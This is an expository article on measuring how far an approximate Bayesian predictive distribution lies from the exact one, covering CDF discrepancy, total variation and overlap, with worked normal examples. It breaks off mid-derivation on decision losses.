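# Measuring the distance between an approximate and an exact predictive distribution: CDF discrepancy, total variation, Hellinger distance and overlap

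## Exact and approximate predictive distributions

A predictive distribution is the probability distribution that a forecaster states for a future value, given the data so far. For tomorrow's share return, it assigns a probability to every range of returns, such as a 5% chance of a return below −2%. Bayesian statistics specifies how to calculate the exact predictive distribution, but the calculation is often impossible or takes too long. Forecasters then use an approximation, and they want to know how far it is from the exact distribution. *Approximate Bayesian Forecasting* (Frazier, Maneesoonthorn and colleagues, 2017; published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2019) uses four measures of that distance: the integrated squared difference between the cumulative distribution functions, the total variation distance, the Hellinger distance and the squared overlap coefficient.

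### From parameter to predictive

A statistical model describes how data arise, up to some unknown numbers. These are its parameters, written $\theta$. The data are $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, where $T$ is the sample size. Before looking at them the forecaster expresses what is known about $\theta$ as a probability distribution, the prior $p(\theta)$. The model then gives, for any value of $\theta$, the probability $p(y\mid\theta)$ of the data that actually turned up, which statisticians call the likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies the two,

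$$p(\theta\mid y)\;\propto\;p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta),$$

and the result, rescaled so that it integrates to one, is the posterior: the distribution of $\theta$ in the light of the data.

For continuous quantities, these $p$'s are densities. The area under a density over any interval is the probability that the quantity falls in that interval. The cumulative distribution function (CDF) contains the same information. Its value at each point is the probability that the quantity is at or below that point.

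If the forecaster knew $\theta$, the model would yield a forecast of the next observation directly, with density $p(y_{T+1}\mid\theta,y)$. Since nobody knows $\theta$, the Bayesian averages these forecasts over all its possible values, with the posterior as the weights:

$$p(y_{T+1}\mid y)=\int p(y_{T+1}\mid\theta,y)\,p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta .$$

This is the exact predictive distribution, denoted $P$, with density $p$. Plugging in a single best estimate of $\theta$ ignores the uncertainty about $\theta$ and usually makes the forecast too narrow, though it is simpler.

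Suppose, for example, that each observation is normally distributed with unknown mean $\theta$ and variance 0.9, and that nine observations have an average of 0. With a prior so wide that it hardly matters, the posterior for $\theta$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.9/9 = 0.1. The variance of the next observation is the sum of the noise variance (0.9) and the posterior variance of $\theta$ (0.1), so $P$ is the standard normal distribution $N(0,1)$, where the first number is the mean and the second is the variance.

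### What the approximation changes

An approximate predictive, $G$ with density $g$, is the same average taken over a substitute for the posterior. Writing $q(\theta)$ for the substitute,

$$g(y_{T+1}\mid y)=\int p(y_{T+1}\mid\theta,y)\,q(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

Subtract one integral from the other and everything cancels except the weights:

$$g(y_{T+1}\mid y)-p(y_{T+1}\mid y)=\int p(y_{T+1}\mid\theta,y)\,\bigl[q(\theta)-p(\theta\mid y)\bigr]\,d\theta .$$

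The model is the same on both sides, and so is the forecast for each given $\theta$. The whole gap between $G$ and $P$ comes from swapping one posterior for another. (Some models also contain hidden quantities that change over time, such as the current volatility of a share price. There the forecaster has to handle the hidden quantity properly as well, or a second error comes in by that route.)

The running example uses two faulty posteriors for the nine observations, whose exact posterior is $N(0, 0.1)$. The first, $N(0.2, 0.1)$, has the wrong centre, and adding the noise variance of 0.9 gives a shifted predictive, $N(0.2, 1)$. The second, $N(0, 0.54)$, is much too wide and gives an over-dispersed predictive, $N(0, 1.2^2)$, with variance 0.9 + 0.54 = 1.44.

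| Predictive | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability below −2 | Probability below 0 | Probability above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, $N(0,1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.500 | 0.023 |
| Shifted, $N(0.2,1)$ | 0.2 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.421 | 0.036 |
| Over-dispersed, $N(0,1.2^2)$ | 0 | 1.2 | 0.048 | 0.500 | 0.048 |

The shifted version moves probability to the right everywhere. The over-dispersed version gives a negative value exactly the same probability as $P$ does, but it doubles the probability of both extremes.

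The too-wide posterior has more than five times the correct variance, but the forecast built on it has a standard deviation only 20% too large, because most of the spread in the next observation is noise that both forecasts share. This presumably explains much of why Frazier and colleagues could find very different posteriors but nearly identical predictives. It is also why a distance between posteriors is a poor substitute for a distance between forecasts.

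### Why forecasters use a substitute

Forecasters usually estimate the exact predictive with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which generates a long chain of random parameter values. The rule for drawing each value depends only on the previous one and is chosen so that, in the long run, the values follow the posterior. The forecaster then averages $p(y_{T+1}\mid\theta,y)$ over the chain.

A finite chain only estimates $P$, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of draws. People still call the method "exact" because enough draws will, in principle, make the error as small as they like. Martin, Frazier and Robert (2021), in *Approximating Bayes in the 21st Century*, concede that a nominally exact method may still have a noticeable error when $m$ is very large.

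MCMC ordinarily needs the value of the likelihood at every step. *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (Martin, Frazier and colleagues, 2022) describes three kinds of problem this method can face. Some models, such as certain continuous-time models of asset prices, are easy to simulate from but have no likelihood that can be written down. Others have so many unknowns that the chain takes impractically long to explore them. With a very large data set, each step is slow because the computer has to go through every observation again. According to the lecture slides *Forecasting with Approximate Bayesian Computation (ABC)* (Martin, 2018), the forecaster may also lack the expertise to build an efficient chain. Saving time can be reason enough to use an approximation. In one example on those slides, the exact predictive took 360 seconds to compute and the approximate one took 3.

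Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) deals with the missing likelihood by simulating data instead of evaluating their probability. It grew up in population genetics in the late 1990s, and Pesonen, Simola and colleagues (2021), in *ABC of the Future*, apply it to problems as far apart as Ebola outbreaks and financial prediction. The basic version goes like this:

1. Draw a value of $\theta$ from the prior.
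2. Simulate an artificial data set of length $T$ from the model with that value.
3. Reduce the artificial and the observed data to a few summary statistics, such as a mean and some autocovariances.
4. Keep the value of $\theta$ if the two sets of summaries lie within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ of each other, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat many times, and treat the values kept as draws from the posterior.

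One forecasts by simulating the next observation from each value kept. Many users keep a fixed share of the draws, such as the closest 1%, instead of fixing $\varepsilon$. According to the review *Generative Modeling* (2025), newer related methods replace the keep-or-discard step with a neural network that estimates the density.

ABC introduces two separate errors. The first arises because summaries usually lose information. Conditioning on them gives the same posterior as conditioning on the full data only when they are sufficient, meaning that they retain all the information in the data about $\theta$. A short list of sufficient summaries almost never exists in the models for which people need ABC. The second error comes from the tolerance, because a forecaster who accepts simulations that only nearly match the observed summaries accepts values of $\theta$ that the data would have ruled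 out.

The average of the nine observations is a sufficient summary, so using it loses no information, but the tolerance still widens the distribution of $\theta$. With a very wide prior, the accepted values of $\theta$ have variance $0.1+\varepsilon^2/3$. At $\varepsilon = 1.15$ this is about 0.54, the variance used in the over-dispersed example, and the distribution is close to normal but not exactly normal. Halving the tolerance would reduce the variance to about 0.21, but it would also roughly halve the number of accepted draws. That loss is acceptable with one summary but far too large with ten, because all ten have to match at once.

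Variational approximation uses numerical optimisation to search a family of convenient distributions for the member closest to the posterior. The family often treats the parameters as independent, and closeness is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (an average log ratio of two densities). The method can handle models and data sets too large for MCMC, but it requires a likelihood, and more computing cannot bring the approximation closer to the posterior than the best member of the family.

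The two substitutes tend to err in opposite directions. ABC typically gives a posterior that is too wide because it discards information. *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* (Wang and Blei, 2019) shows that, for variational methods that treat the parameters as independent, the posterior in large samples is, if anything, too narrow. The over-dispersed example therefore resembles an ABC error more than a variational one.

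### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People confuse three questions: whether $G$ is close to $P$, whether $P$ is close to the truth, and whether $G$ forecasts well. An answer to one can be quite misleading about the others.

Wang and Blei measure approximation error and misspecification error separately. The approximation error is the distance from the approximate predictive to the exact one, and the misspecification error is the distance from the exact predictive to the distribution that generates the data. They prove that, under their conditions, the approximation error vanishes as data accumulate, but the error from a wrong model remains. "Exact" means only that the forecaster has done the Bayesian calculation correctly for the assumed model. Martin points out that if this model is wrong, it is no longer clear in what sense $P$ remains the gold standard.

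Whether $G$ forecasts well is a matter of comparing it with what happens, and for this forecasters use scoring rules. A scoring rule $S(G,y)$ takes a predictive distribution and the value that occurred and returns a number. With the convention that higher is better, the rule is proper if, when outcomes really follow a distribution $F$, no forecast has a higher expected score than $F$ itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim F}\,S(F,y)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim F}\,S(G,y)\quad\text{for every } G .$$

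A scoring rule $S(G,y)$ is strictly proper if, when $y$ is drawn from $F$, only $G=F$ maximizes the expected score. A forecaster then gains nothing in expectation by reporting a distribution other than the one they believe. The most common example is the log score, $S(G,y)=\log g(y)$, where $g$ is the density of $G$. Much of the recent literature, including *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), reverses the sign and treats the score as a penalty, but the two conventions are equivalent. To compare two forecasters, one averages their scores over many outcomes.

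In the running example, suppose first that $P$ is the true distribution. The expected log scores are then −1.419 for $P$, −1.439 for the shifted approximation and −1.448 for the over-dispersed one. $P$ has the highest expected score, as the true distribution must, but the differences are small. The average gap of 0.02 between $P$ and the shifted forecast would reach twice its standard error only after about 400 outcomes, so a short run of forecasts can easily fail to separate two distributions that differ. Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and Martin (2021) found in *Variational Bayes in State Space Models* that inaccurate variational posteriors often reduced predictive accuracy only slightly over short evaluation periods, but that in certain settings the loss became meaningful over longer ones.

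Now suppose the true distribution is $N(0.2,1)$ and the nine observations averaged 0 by chance. The distance between $G$ and $P$ is unchanged, but the shifted approximation is now the better forecast, scoring −1.419 against −1.439 for $P$. An approximation can forecast better than the exact predictive distribution just because its error happens to move it towards the true distribution.

Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scoring rules can rank two imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule has to depend on the application. Some researchers start from that choice and no longer target $P$. In *ABC-based Forecasting in State Space Models* (2023), which deals with misspecified models, the goal is good performance on a measure of predictive accuracy that the user picks.

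### The four measures

The four measures describe only how close $G$ is to $P$. They use neither outcomes nor the true distribution. They do require $P$, or at least a good estimate of it, which a forecaster who turns to $G$ because $P$ is out of reach does not have. The measures are therefore useful mainly in experiments on models where both predictives can be computed. Frazier and colleagues justify their own experiments as a guide to what one might expect where only $G$ is available. They also see a practical use where MCMC is possible but laborious, since a forecaster who finds that an approximation needing less computation matches the exact predictive can use the approximation from then on.

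The integrated squared CDF difference squares the vertical gap between the two CDFs at every point and integrates the result over the whole line. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $G$ assign to the same event. The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the two densities, which makes it more sensitive to places where one distribution has almost no probability and the other has some. The overlap coefficient is the area that lies under both density curves at once. Frazier and colleagues plot its square, which equals 1 when the two distributions are identical and falls towards 0 as they separate, while the other three measures rise.

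## The integrated squared difference between the CDFs

Written as a formula, the first of the four measures is

$$D(P,G)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F_P(x)-F_G(x)\bigr)^2\,dx ,$$

where $F_P$ and $F_G$ are the CDFs of $P$ and $G$. Squaring the gap between them stops positive and negative gaps from cancelling. It also makes a tall, narrow gap count for more than a low, wide one with the same area.

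In the running example, the CDF of the shifted predictive $N(0.2,1)$ lies below that of $P=N(0,1)$ everywhere, with a maximum gap of 0.080. The CDF of the over-dispersed predictive $N(0,1.2^2)$ crosses that of $P$ at zero, with a maximum gap of only 0.044 on either side. This maximum gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The integrated squared difference is $D=0.0113$ for the shifted predictive and $D=0.0051$ for the over-dispersed one.

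Statisticians call $D$ the Cramér distance or the integrated quadratic distance. They also use the energy distance, which *Energy distance and evolution problems* (2025) explains is exactly $2D$ in one dimension. The same paper points out that $\sqrt D$ is a metric but $D$ is not. A metric must satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two distributions never exceeds the distance via a third. $D$ violates this between $N(0,1)$ and $N(0.4,1)$, where the direct distance is 0.0448 but the two steps via $N(0.2,1)$ are 0.0113 each, a total of only 0.0226. The inequality holds for $\sqrt D$, with a direct distance of 0.2117 and a total of 0.2123 via $N(0.2,1)$. Values from different papers are comparable only if they treat the square root and the factor of two in the same way.

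### Units and range

A CDF has no units, so $D$ takes its units from $dx$, which has the units of the outcome. For temperatures in degrees, $D$ is in degrees. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, count this as an advantage. $D$ also has two other properties they want in a measure for checking simulations against data: it responds to every feature of a distribution, not just the mean and variance, and it reduces to the distance $|x-y|$ when each forecast puts all its probability on a single value.

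The disadvantage is that the integrated squared difference depends on the units of the outcome. If the running example describes returns in per cent, recording them as decimals changes the value from 0.0113 to 0.000113, although the forecasts are the same. Its square root changes by a factor of 10. A value of $D$ therefore means little until one compares it with the spread of $P$.

$D$ also has no upper limit, although it is finite whenever both distributions have finite means. It is 8.87 between $N(0,1)$ and $N(10,1)$ and 18.87 between $N(0,1)$ and $N(20,1)$, so it keeps growing even when the distributions already barely overlap.

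### The same number from average distances

There is a second way to write $D$, without any CDFs. Let $X$ and $X'$ be independent draws from $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ independent draws from $G$. Then

$$D(P,G)=\mathbb E|X-Y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|Y-Y'| .$$

*Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) gives a short proof. The distance $|X-Y|$ is the length of the stretch between the two draws, and a point $u$ lies in that stretch when one draw is at or below $u$ and the other is above it. For independent draws this has probability

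$$F_P(u)\bigl(1-F_G(u)\bigr)+F_G(u)\bigl(1-F_P(u)\bigr)=F_P(u)+F_G(u)-2F_P(u)F_G(u),$$

and integrating over $u$ gives $\mathbb E|X-Y|$. For two draws from $P$ the same argument gives $2F_P-2F_P^2$ under the integral, and for two draws from $G$ it gives $2F_G-2F_G^2$. Subtract half of each from the first expression, and what remains is $F_P^2-2F_PF_G+F_G^2$, the squared gap.

So $D$ compares the average distance between a draw from $P$ and a draw from $G$ with the average distance between two draws from the same distribution, for each of $P$ and $G$. If $P$ and $G$ are the same, these averages are all equal and $D$ is zero.

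For normal distributions all three averages are easy to compute, because the difference of two independent normal draws is again normal.

| Approximation | $\mathbb E\lvert X-Y\rvert$ | $\tfrac12\mathbb E\lvert X-X'\rvert$ | $\tfrac12\mathbb E\lvert Y-Y'\rvert$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted, $N(0.2,1)$ | 1.1396 | 0.5642 | 0.5642 | 0.0113 |
| Over-dispersed, $N(0,1.2^2)$ | 1.2463 | 0.5642 | 0.6770 | 0.0051 |

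Each $D$ is a small difference between much larger averages, so if those averages are estimated from simulated draws, their errors can be large relative to $D$. The formula also requires finite means. For two Cauchy distributions, whose tails are so heavy that they have no mean, the CDF integral can be finite even though all three averages are infinite.

### What the measure costs a forecaster

$D$ has a direct meaning as a loss in forecasting, through a scoring rule called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a forecast $G$ and an outcome $y$ it is

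$$\mathrm{CRPS}(G,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F_G(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2dx ,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}$ equals 1 if $y\le x$ and 0 otherwise. In this form it is a penalty, so lower is better. The indicator, as a function of $x$, is the CDF of a forecast that names $y$ with certainty. The CRPS is thus $D$ again, measured between the forecast and the outcome.

The CRPS can also be seen as the total score for a series of yes-or-no forecasts. For each threshold $x$, the forecaster gives a probability $F_G(x)$ that the outcome will be at or below $x$, and the CRPS integrates the squared error of that probability over all thresholds. When the forecast is a single value, the CRPS equals the absolute error. For that reason, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend it for comparing probabilistic forecasts with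 single-number ones. Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as the most popular scoring rule for real-valued variables in meteorology.

Suppose now that the outcome $Y$ really follows $P$. At a fixed threshold $x$, the indicator is 1 with probability $F_P(x)$, so its mean is $F_P(x)$ and its variance is $F_P(x)(1-F_P(x))$. The expected squared error of any stated probability is the squared bias plus this variance:

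$$\mathbb E\bigl(F_G(x)-\mathbf 1\{Y\le x\}\bigr)^2=\bigl(F_G(x)-F_P(x)\bigr)^2+F_P(x)\bigl(1-F_P(x)\bigr).$$

Integrating over $x$ gives

$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{CRPS}(G,Y)=D(P,G)+\int F_P(x)\bigl(1-F_P(x)\bigr)\,dx .$$

The last integral does not involve $G$, and $D(P,P)=0$, so the integral is the expected penalty for issuing $P$ itself. $D$ is therefore the expected extra penalty for issuing $G$ when outcomes follow $P$. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of quantity the excess risk, and calls the expected penalty for a perfect forecast the Bayes risk.

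In the running example, the unavoidable penalty is 0.5642. The shifted forecast raises the penalty to 0.5755 (2.0%), and the over-dispersed forecast raises it to 0.5693 (0.9%). These percentage increases don't depend on the units, which makes them easier to interpret than $D$.

The log score ranks the two approximations in the opposite order, with an expected loss of 0.020 for the shift and 0.030 for the extra spread. For small errors in a normal forecast, an error in the mean raises the expected CRPS about twice as much as an equally large error in the standard deviation, but it raises the expected loss under the log score only half as much. Whether the shifted or the over-dispersed forecast is closer to $P$ therefore depends on which loss matters.

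All this assumes that $P$ is the true distribution. If outcomes follow some other distribution $F$, the expected CRPS of $G$ exceeds that of $P$ by $D(F,G)-D(F,P)$, which is negative whenever $G$ is closer to $F$ than $P$ is. A difference in average scores on real outcomes therefore estimates $D(P,G)$ only if $P$ is very close to the true distribution.

Frazier and colleagues report average CRPS values in an experiment where that condition probably holds, with 500 or more simulated observations from a correctly specified time series model. Over 500 forecasts, the exact predictive had an average penalty of 0.56, and four ABC approximations had average penalties of 0.56 or 0.57. The random shocks in the model have standard deviation 1, so the lowest possible expected penalty is 0.564, as in the running example. Rounding to two decimals can hide a distance of 0.005.

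Squaring the gap between the CDFs matters when one compares forecasts with data. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show that integrating the absolute gap instead, $\int|F_P-F_G|\,dx$, can favour the wrong forecast. This integral is known as the area validation metric or the Wasserstein distance of order 1. Suppose outcomes are uniform on $[0,1]$ and we take a single observation. The true distribution has an expected distance of 1/3 from that observation, whereas a forecast that names 0.5 with certainty has an expected distance of only 1/4. The area metric therefore gives forecasters an incentive to overstate their certainty. With squared gaps, the expected distances are 1/6 and 1/4, so the true distribution scores better.

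### Sensitivity to distance

Suppose $G$ agrees with $P$ except that it moves a narrow lump of probability $\varepsilon$ a distance $d$ to the right. Between the old and the new position, the CDFs differ by $\varepsilon$, and elsewhere they agree. So

$$D\approx\varepsilon^2 d .$$

Moving 5% of the probability by one unit gives an integrated squared difference of 0.0025, and moving it by four units gives 0.0100. This property is known in the literature as sensitivity to distance. A forecast that puts probability near the right place gets a smaller penalty than one that puts it far away.

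Statisticians disagree about whether a measure should have this property. The log score does not have it, because it depends only on the density at the value that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery cite José Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that only the probability a scientist gives to a small interval around the true value should count. Gneiting and Raftery consider this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have argued the opposite. They find sensitivity to distance particularly desirable for forecasts with several peaks, which may put probability close to the outcome without hitting it. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, conclude that the choice is ultimately subjective. It presumably depends on how much a near miss matters. A grid operator who expects demand of 50 gigawatts and gets 51 has a small problem, so $D$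 seems the natural measure for that use. A bank that must hold capital against any loss beyond a fixed limit cares a great deal about which side of the limit the probability lies on.

A weakness of $D$ is that it can be tiny even when $G$ gives rare events badly wrong probabilities, because the formula $\varepsilon^2d$ squares the probability moved but not the distance. Moving 1% of the probability by five units adds just 0.0005 to $D$, less than a twentieth of what the shift of 0.2 adds. The over-dispersed forecast doubles the probability of a value beyond $\pm2$, yet those two tails contribute only about 8% of its $D$.

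### Shift and dispersion

The value of $D$ alone is not enough to tell what kind of error $G$ has. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) splits $D$ into four parts that add up to it exactly, one each for $G$ lying too high, lying too low, being too wide and being too narrow.

Their construction compares central intervals. The central interval with coverage 50%, for instance, runs from the 25% quantile to the 75% quantile. They take a central interval of $G$ at one coverage level and a central interval of $P$ at another, and ask two things about the pair:

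- How far would one interval have to move to lie inside the other? This goes into a shift part, with an extra contribution if the intervals do not even overlap.
- Is the interval with the lower coverage nevertheless the longer one? If so, the difference in length goes into a dispersion part.

Integrating over all pairs of coverage levels gives the four parts. Shifting $G$ left or right leaves the dispersion parts unchanged. Resin and colleagues prove that, for symmetric distributions of the same shape, no other split satisfies a short list of natural conditions like this one.

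For two normal distributions the parts have simple formulas. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the means, $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_G$ the standard deviations, and $\rho=\sqrt{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_G^2}$. With $\phi$ and $\Phi$ for the standard normal density and CDF,

$$\text{dispersion}=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\rho-\frac{\sigma_P+\sigma_G}{\sqrt\pi},$$

$$\text{shift}=\delta\bigl(2\Phi(\delta/\rho)-1\bigr)-2\rho\bigl(\phi(0)-\phi(\delta/\rho)\bigr).$$

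(The paper prints $\tau$ in place of the $\rho$ before the last bracket, but the parts only add up with $\rho$.)

Each approximation in the running example has only one fault. The 0.0113 is all upward shift, and the 0.0051 is all excess dispersion. The split becomes useful for an approximation with both faults, such as $N(0.2,1.2^2)$. Its $D$ is 0.0153, of which 0.0102 is shift and 0.0051, or a third, is dispersion. The area validation metric has a similar split, but dispersion accounts for 68% of it for the same pair of distributions.

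Resin and colleagues prove that, for normal distributions in general, dispersion never has a larger share in $D$ than in the area metric. They found the same pattern in real data when they re-examined how well 29 climate models reproduce Europe's summer temperature maxima. Most models were systematically too warm or too cold, and the models were consistently too spread out. The excess spread made up a substantial part of the area metric for some models, but its share of $D$ was mostly negligible.

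ABC tends to produce posteriors that are too wide, and $D$ gives that error comparatively little weight. So a small $D$ is weaker evidence than it seems that an ABC-based forecast matches the exact one well, at least for a user who cares about the tails.

### Weighted versions

Such a user can put a weight function $w(x)\ge0$ under the integral:

$$D_w(P,G)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F_P(x)-F_G(x)\bigr)^2\,w(x)\,dx .$$

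Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show that $D_w$ is still the expected loss under a proper scoring rule if the total weight $\int w(x)\,dx$ is finite and both distributions have finite means.

A risk manager who cares only about returns between −6 and −2 can give them weight 1 and all other returns weight 0. The distance from $P$ is then 0.00022 for the over-dispersed forecast and 0.00002 for the shifted one. The over-dispersed forecast was the closer of the two under equal weights, but it is now more than ten times as far from $P$ as the shifted one. With zero weights, however, $D_w$ can be zero for two different distributions, as long as their CDFs agree wherever the weight is positive.

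### A trap in the formula of Frazier and colleagues

Anyone who tries to reproduce the comparison by Frazier and colleagues runs into an ambiguity. Their text describes an RMSE (root mean squared error) based on the distance between the two CDFs. The formula printed with it, equation (17), is

$$\int(dP_{\mathbf y}-dG_{\mathbf y})^2\,d\mu ,$$

where $\mu$ is ordinary length and the subscript marks the data. In their formula for the Hellinger distance, just below, $\sqrt{dP_{\mathbf y}}$ stands for the square root of a density. Read in the same notation, equation (17) is the squared difference between the densities,

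$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(p(x)-g(x)\bigr)^2dx ,$$

and that is a different measure. For the running example it reverses the ranking.

| Approximation | Squared CDF difference, $D$ | $\sqrt D$ | Squared density difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted, $N(0.2,1)$ | 0.0113 | 0.106 | 0.0056 |
| Over-dispersed, $N(0,1.2^2)$ | 0.0051 | 0.072 | 0.0064 |

Widening a normal distribution lowers its peak, here from 0.399 to 0.332, and the density version measures this difference in height directly. The same change produces only a modest gap between the CDFs on either side of the centre.

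The density version is also insensitive to distance. Once a displaced lump of probability no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further does not change the measure. The measure's units are the inverse of the outcome's, so switching returns from per cent to decimals multiplies it by 100, whereas $D$ shrinks by the same factor. It has a corresponding proper scoring rule, the quadratic score $2g(y)-\int g(x)^2dx$, where higher values are better. Gneiting and Raftery show that the expected loss under this score is the squared density difference. Frazier and colleagues use both the quadratic score and the CRPS elsewhere in their paper, so their choice of scores does not settle which version they meant.

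The CDF reading is probably right, since both the description and the label support it. Even on that reading, the RMSE is not $\sqrt D$, because it averages over a grid of points instead of integrating. For the shifted forecast, an evenly spaced fine grid from −5 to 5 gives an RMSE of 0.034, and one from −10 to 10 gives 0.024. The extra points lower the average because they lie where both CDFs are practically 0 or both are practically 1.

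Frazier and colleagues mainly use the measure to see whether it falls as the sample grows. For predictives with bounded densities and moderate tails, both versions go to zero when the two distributions converge, so that conclusion should hold under either version. A ranking of several approximations at one sample size might depend on which version is used.

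## Total variation and the overlap coefficient

The integrated squared CDF difference $D$ sums errors over the whole line, so a small value does not rule out a serious error in one particular probability. Often one probability is all the forecaster needs, such as the chance of a loss beyond a limit or of a return inside some band. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest error that $G$ makes in any such probability:

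$$\mathrm{TV}(P,G)=\sup_B\,|P(B)-G(B)| .$$

Here $B$ is an event, meaning any set of outcomes, such as "below −2", "between −1 and 1" or "further than 3 from zero". The supremum is the smallest number that no gap exceeds, and some event always attains it when the distributions have densities. TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common.

### Finding the worst event

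Nobody can check every event, but the densities show where to look. For any $B$,

$$P(B)-G(B)=\int_B\bigl(p(x)-g(x)\bigr)\,dx .$$

Points where $p$ exceeds $g$ raise this integral, and points where $g$ exceeds $p$ lower it, so the event $B^*=\{x:p(x)>g(x)\}$ maximizes it.

Both densities integrate to 1, so the area by which $p$ exceeds $g$ in some places must equal the area by which $g$ exceeds $p$ in others. Each of these areas is half of the total area between the curves, which gives a second formula for TV:

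$$\mathrm{TV}(P,G)=P(B^*)-G(B^*)=\tfrac12\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|p(x)-g(x)|\,dx .$$

For counts and other discrete outcomes, a sum over the possible values replaces the integral.

In the running example, the shifted predictive density crosses the density of $P$ once, halfway between the two means. The over-dispersed density is lower in the middle and higher in both tails, so it crosses the density of $P$ twice.

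| Approximation | Event where $p>g$ | Probability under $P$ | Probability under $G$ | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted, $N(0.2,1)$ | below 0.1 | 0.540 | 0.460 | 0.080 |
| Over-dispersed, $N(0,1.2^2)$ | between −1.09 and 1.09 | 0.725 | 0.637 | 0.088 |

By this measure, the over-dispersed forecast is slightly further from $P$ than the shifted one, although its $D$ was less than half as large. The two measures also scale differently for small errors. Doubling the shift from 0.2 to 0.4 roughly doubles TV, to 0.159, but quadruples $D$. Their values, such as a TV of 0.080 and a $D$ of 0.0113 for the shift of 0.2, therefore can't be compared directly.

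TV has no units. Recording returns as decimals instead of per cent doesn't change it, and neither does taking logarithms of a positive outcome, because every event on the old scale corresponds to an event on the new one with the same probability. TV is also a metric without taking a square root, because the triangle inequality holds for each event separately.

### The area under both curves

The overlap coefficient is the area that lies under both densities at once. At each point the lower of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, so

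$$\int\min\{p,g\}\,dx=\tfrac12\int\bigl(p+g-|p-g|\bigr)\,dx=1-\mathrm{TV}(P,G).$$

The overlap is 0.920 for the shifted predictive and 0.912 for the over-dispersed one. A plot by Frazier and colleagues, for a model of count data, shows the identity in colour. The brown area is the probability that the exact and approximate forecasts share, which is the overlap. The red area is the excess of the approximate forecast and the grey area is the excess of the exact one, and each equals TV.

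*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a paper on credit scoring, recommends the overlap because people without statistical training can understand it. A value of 0.8 means that the two distributions have 80% of their probability in common. A simulation can illustrate this by producing pairs of values, one distributed as $P$ and the other as $G$. For the shifted predictive, the simulation draws a single value from the shared area with probability 0.920 and uses it for both. Otherwise, it draws the first value from the region where $p$ exceeds $g$, in proportion to the excess, and the second in the same way from the region where $g$ exceeds $p$. The two values then coincide 92% of the time. No other scheme can make them coincide more often, because the first value must fall in $B^*$ and the second outside it with probability at least $P(B^*)-G(B^*)$.

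Total variation also determines how well a player can guess which distribution a value came from. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between $P$ and $G$, draws one value from the chosen distribution and shows it to a player who knows both densities. The player's best strategy is to name the distribution with the higher density at that value, which succeeds with probability $\tfrac12(1+\mathrm{TV})$. For the shifted predictive, the player is right 54% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

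*Predictive Concordance for Parameter Optimisation and Mixture Synthesis* (2026) builds a measure of agreement on the same game but does not make the player choose. The player works out the probability of each distribution given the value, and the measure, called the expected misclassification rate, is the average probability that goes to the wrong one:

$$\int\frac{p(x)\,g(x)}{p(x)+g(x)}\,dx .$$

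It equals 0.5 when the distributions are identical. For the shifted predictive it is 0.495, while the player who always names the likelier distribution has an error rate of 0.460 on the same pair of forecasts. The value of 0.495 is much closer to 0.5 because its shortfall depends on the square of a small difference between the densities, while the shortfall of the error rate is proportional to the difference itself.

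### What a small TV guarantees

By definition, if $\mathrm{TV}=0.088$, no probability computed from $G$ differs from its value under $P$ by more than 0.088. A 95% prediction interval from the over-dispersed forecast therefore has a probability of at least 86.2% under $P$. Its actual probability is 98.1%, because this approximation makes the intervals too wide.

The same bound is nearly useless for rare events. The over-dispersed forecast gives a return below −2 a probability of 0.048. From that and the TV, the forecaster can conclude only that the exact probability is between 0 and 0.136. The exact value is 0.023. TV limits the absolute error in a probability, but a risk manager who works with probabilities of 1% or 2% needs to limit the relative error.

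A second guarantee concerns averages. Let $L(x)$ be a loss that always lies between 0 and 1. Then

$$\bigl|\mathbb E_P L-\mathbb E_G L\bigr|=\Bigl|\int L(x)\bigl(p(x)-g(x)\bigr)dx\Bigr|\le\mathrm{TV}(P,G).$$

The integral is largest, and equals TV, when $L$ is 1 wherever $p$ exceeds $g$ and 0 elsewhere. For a loss between $a$ and $b$, the bound is $(b-a)\,\mathrm{TV}$. If an insurance contract on the outcome in the running example pays at most €1 million, replacing $P$ with the shifted predictive changes the expected payout by at most about €80,000, whatever the contract's other terms.

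People usually want a forecast in order to choose something. Suppose that each available action $a$ has a loss $L_a$ between 0 and 1, that $a_G$ is the best action according to $G$, and that $a_P$ is the best according to $P$. Applying the bound twice gives

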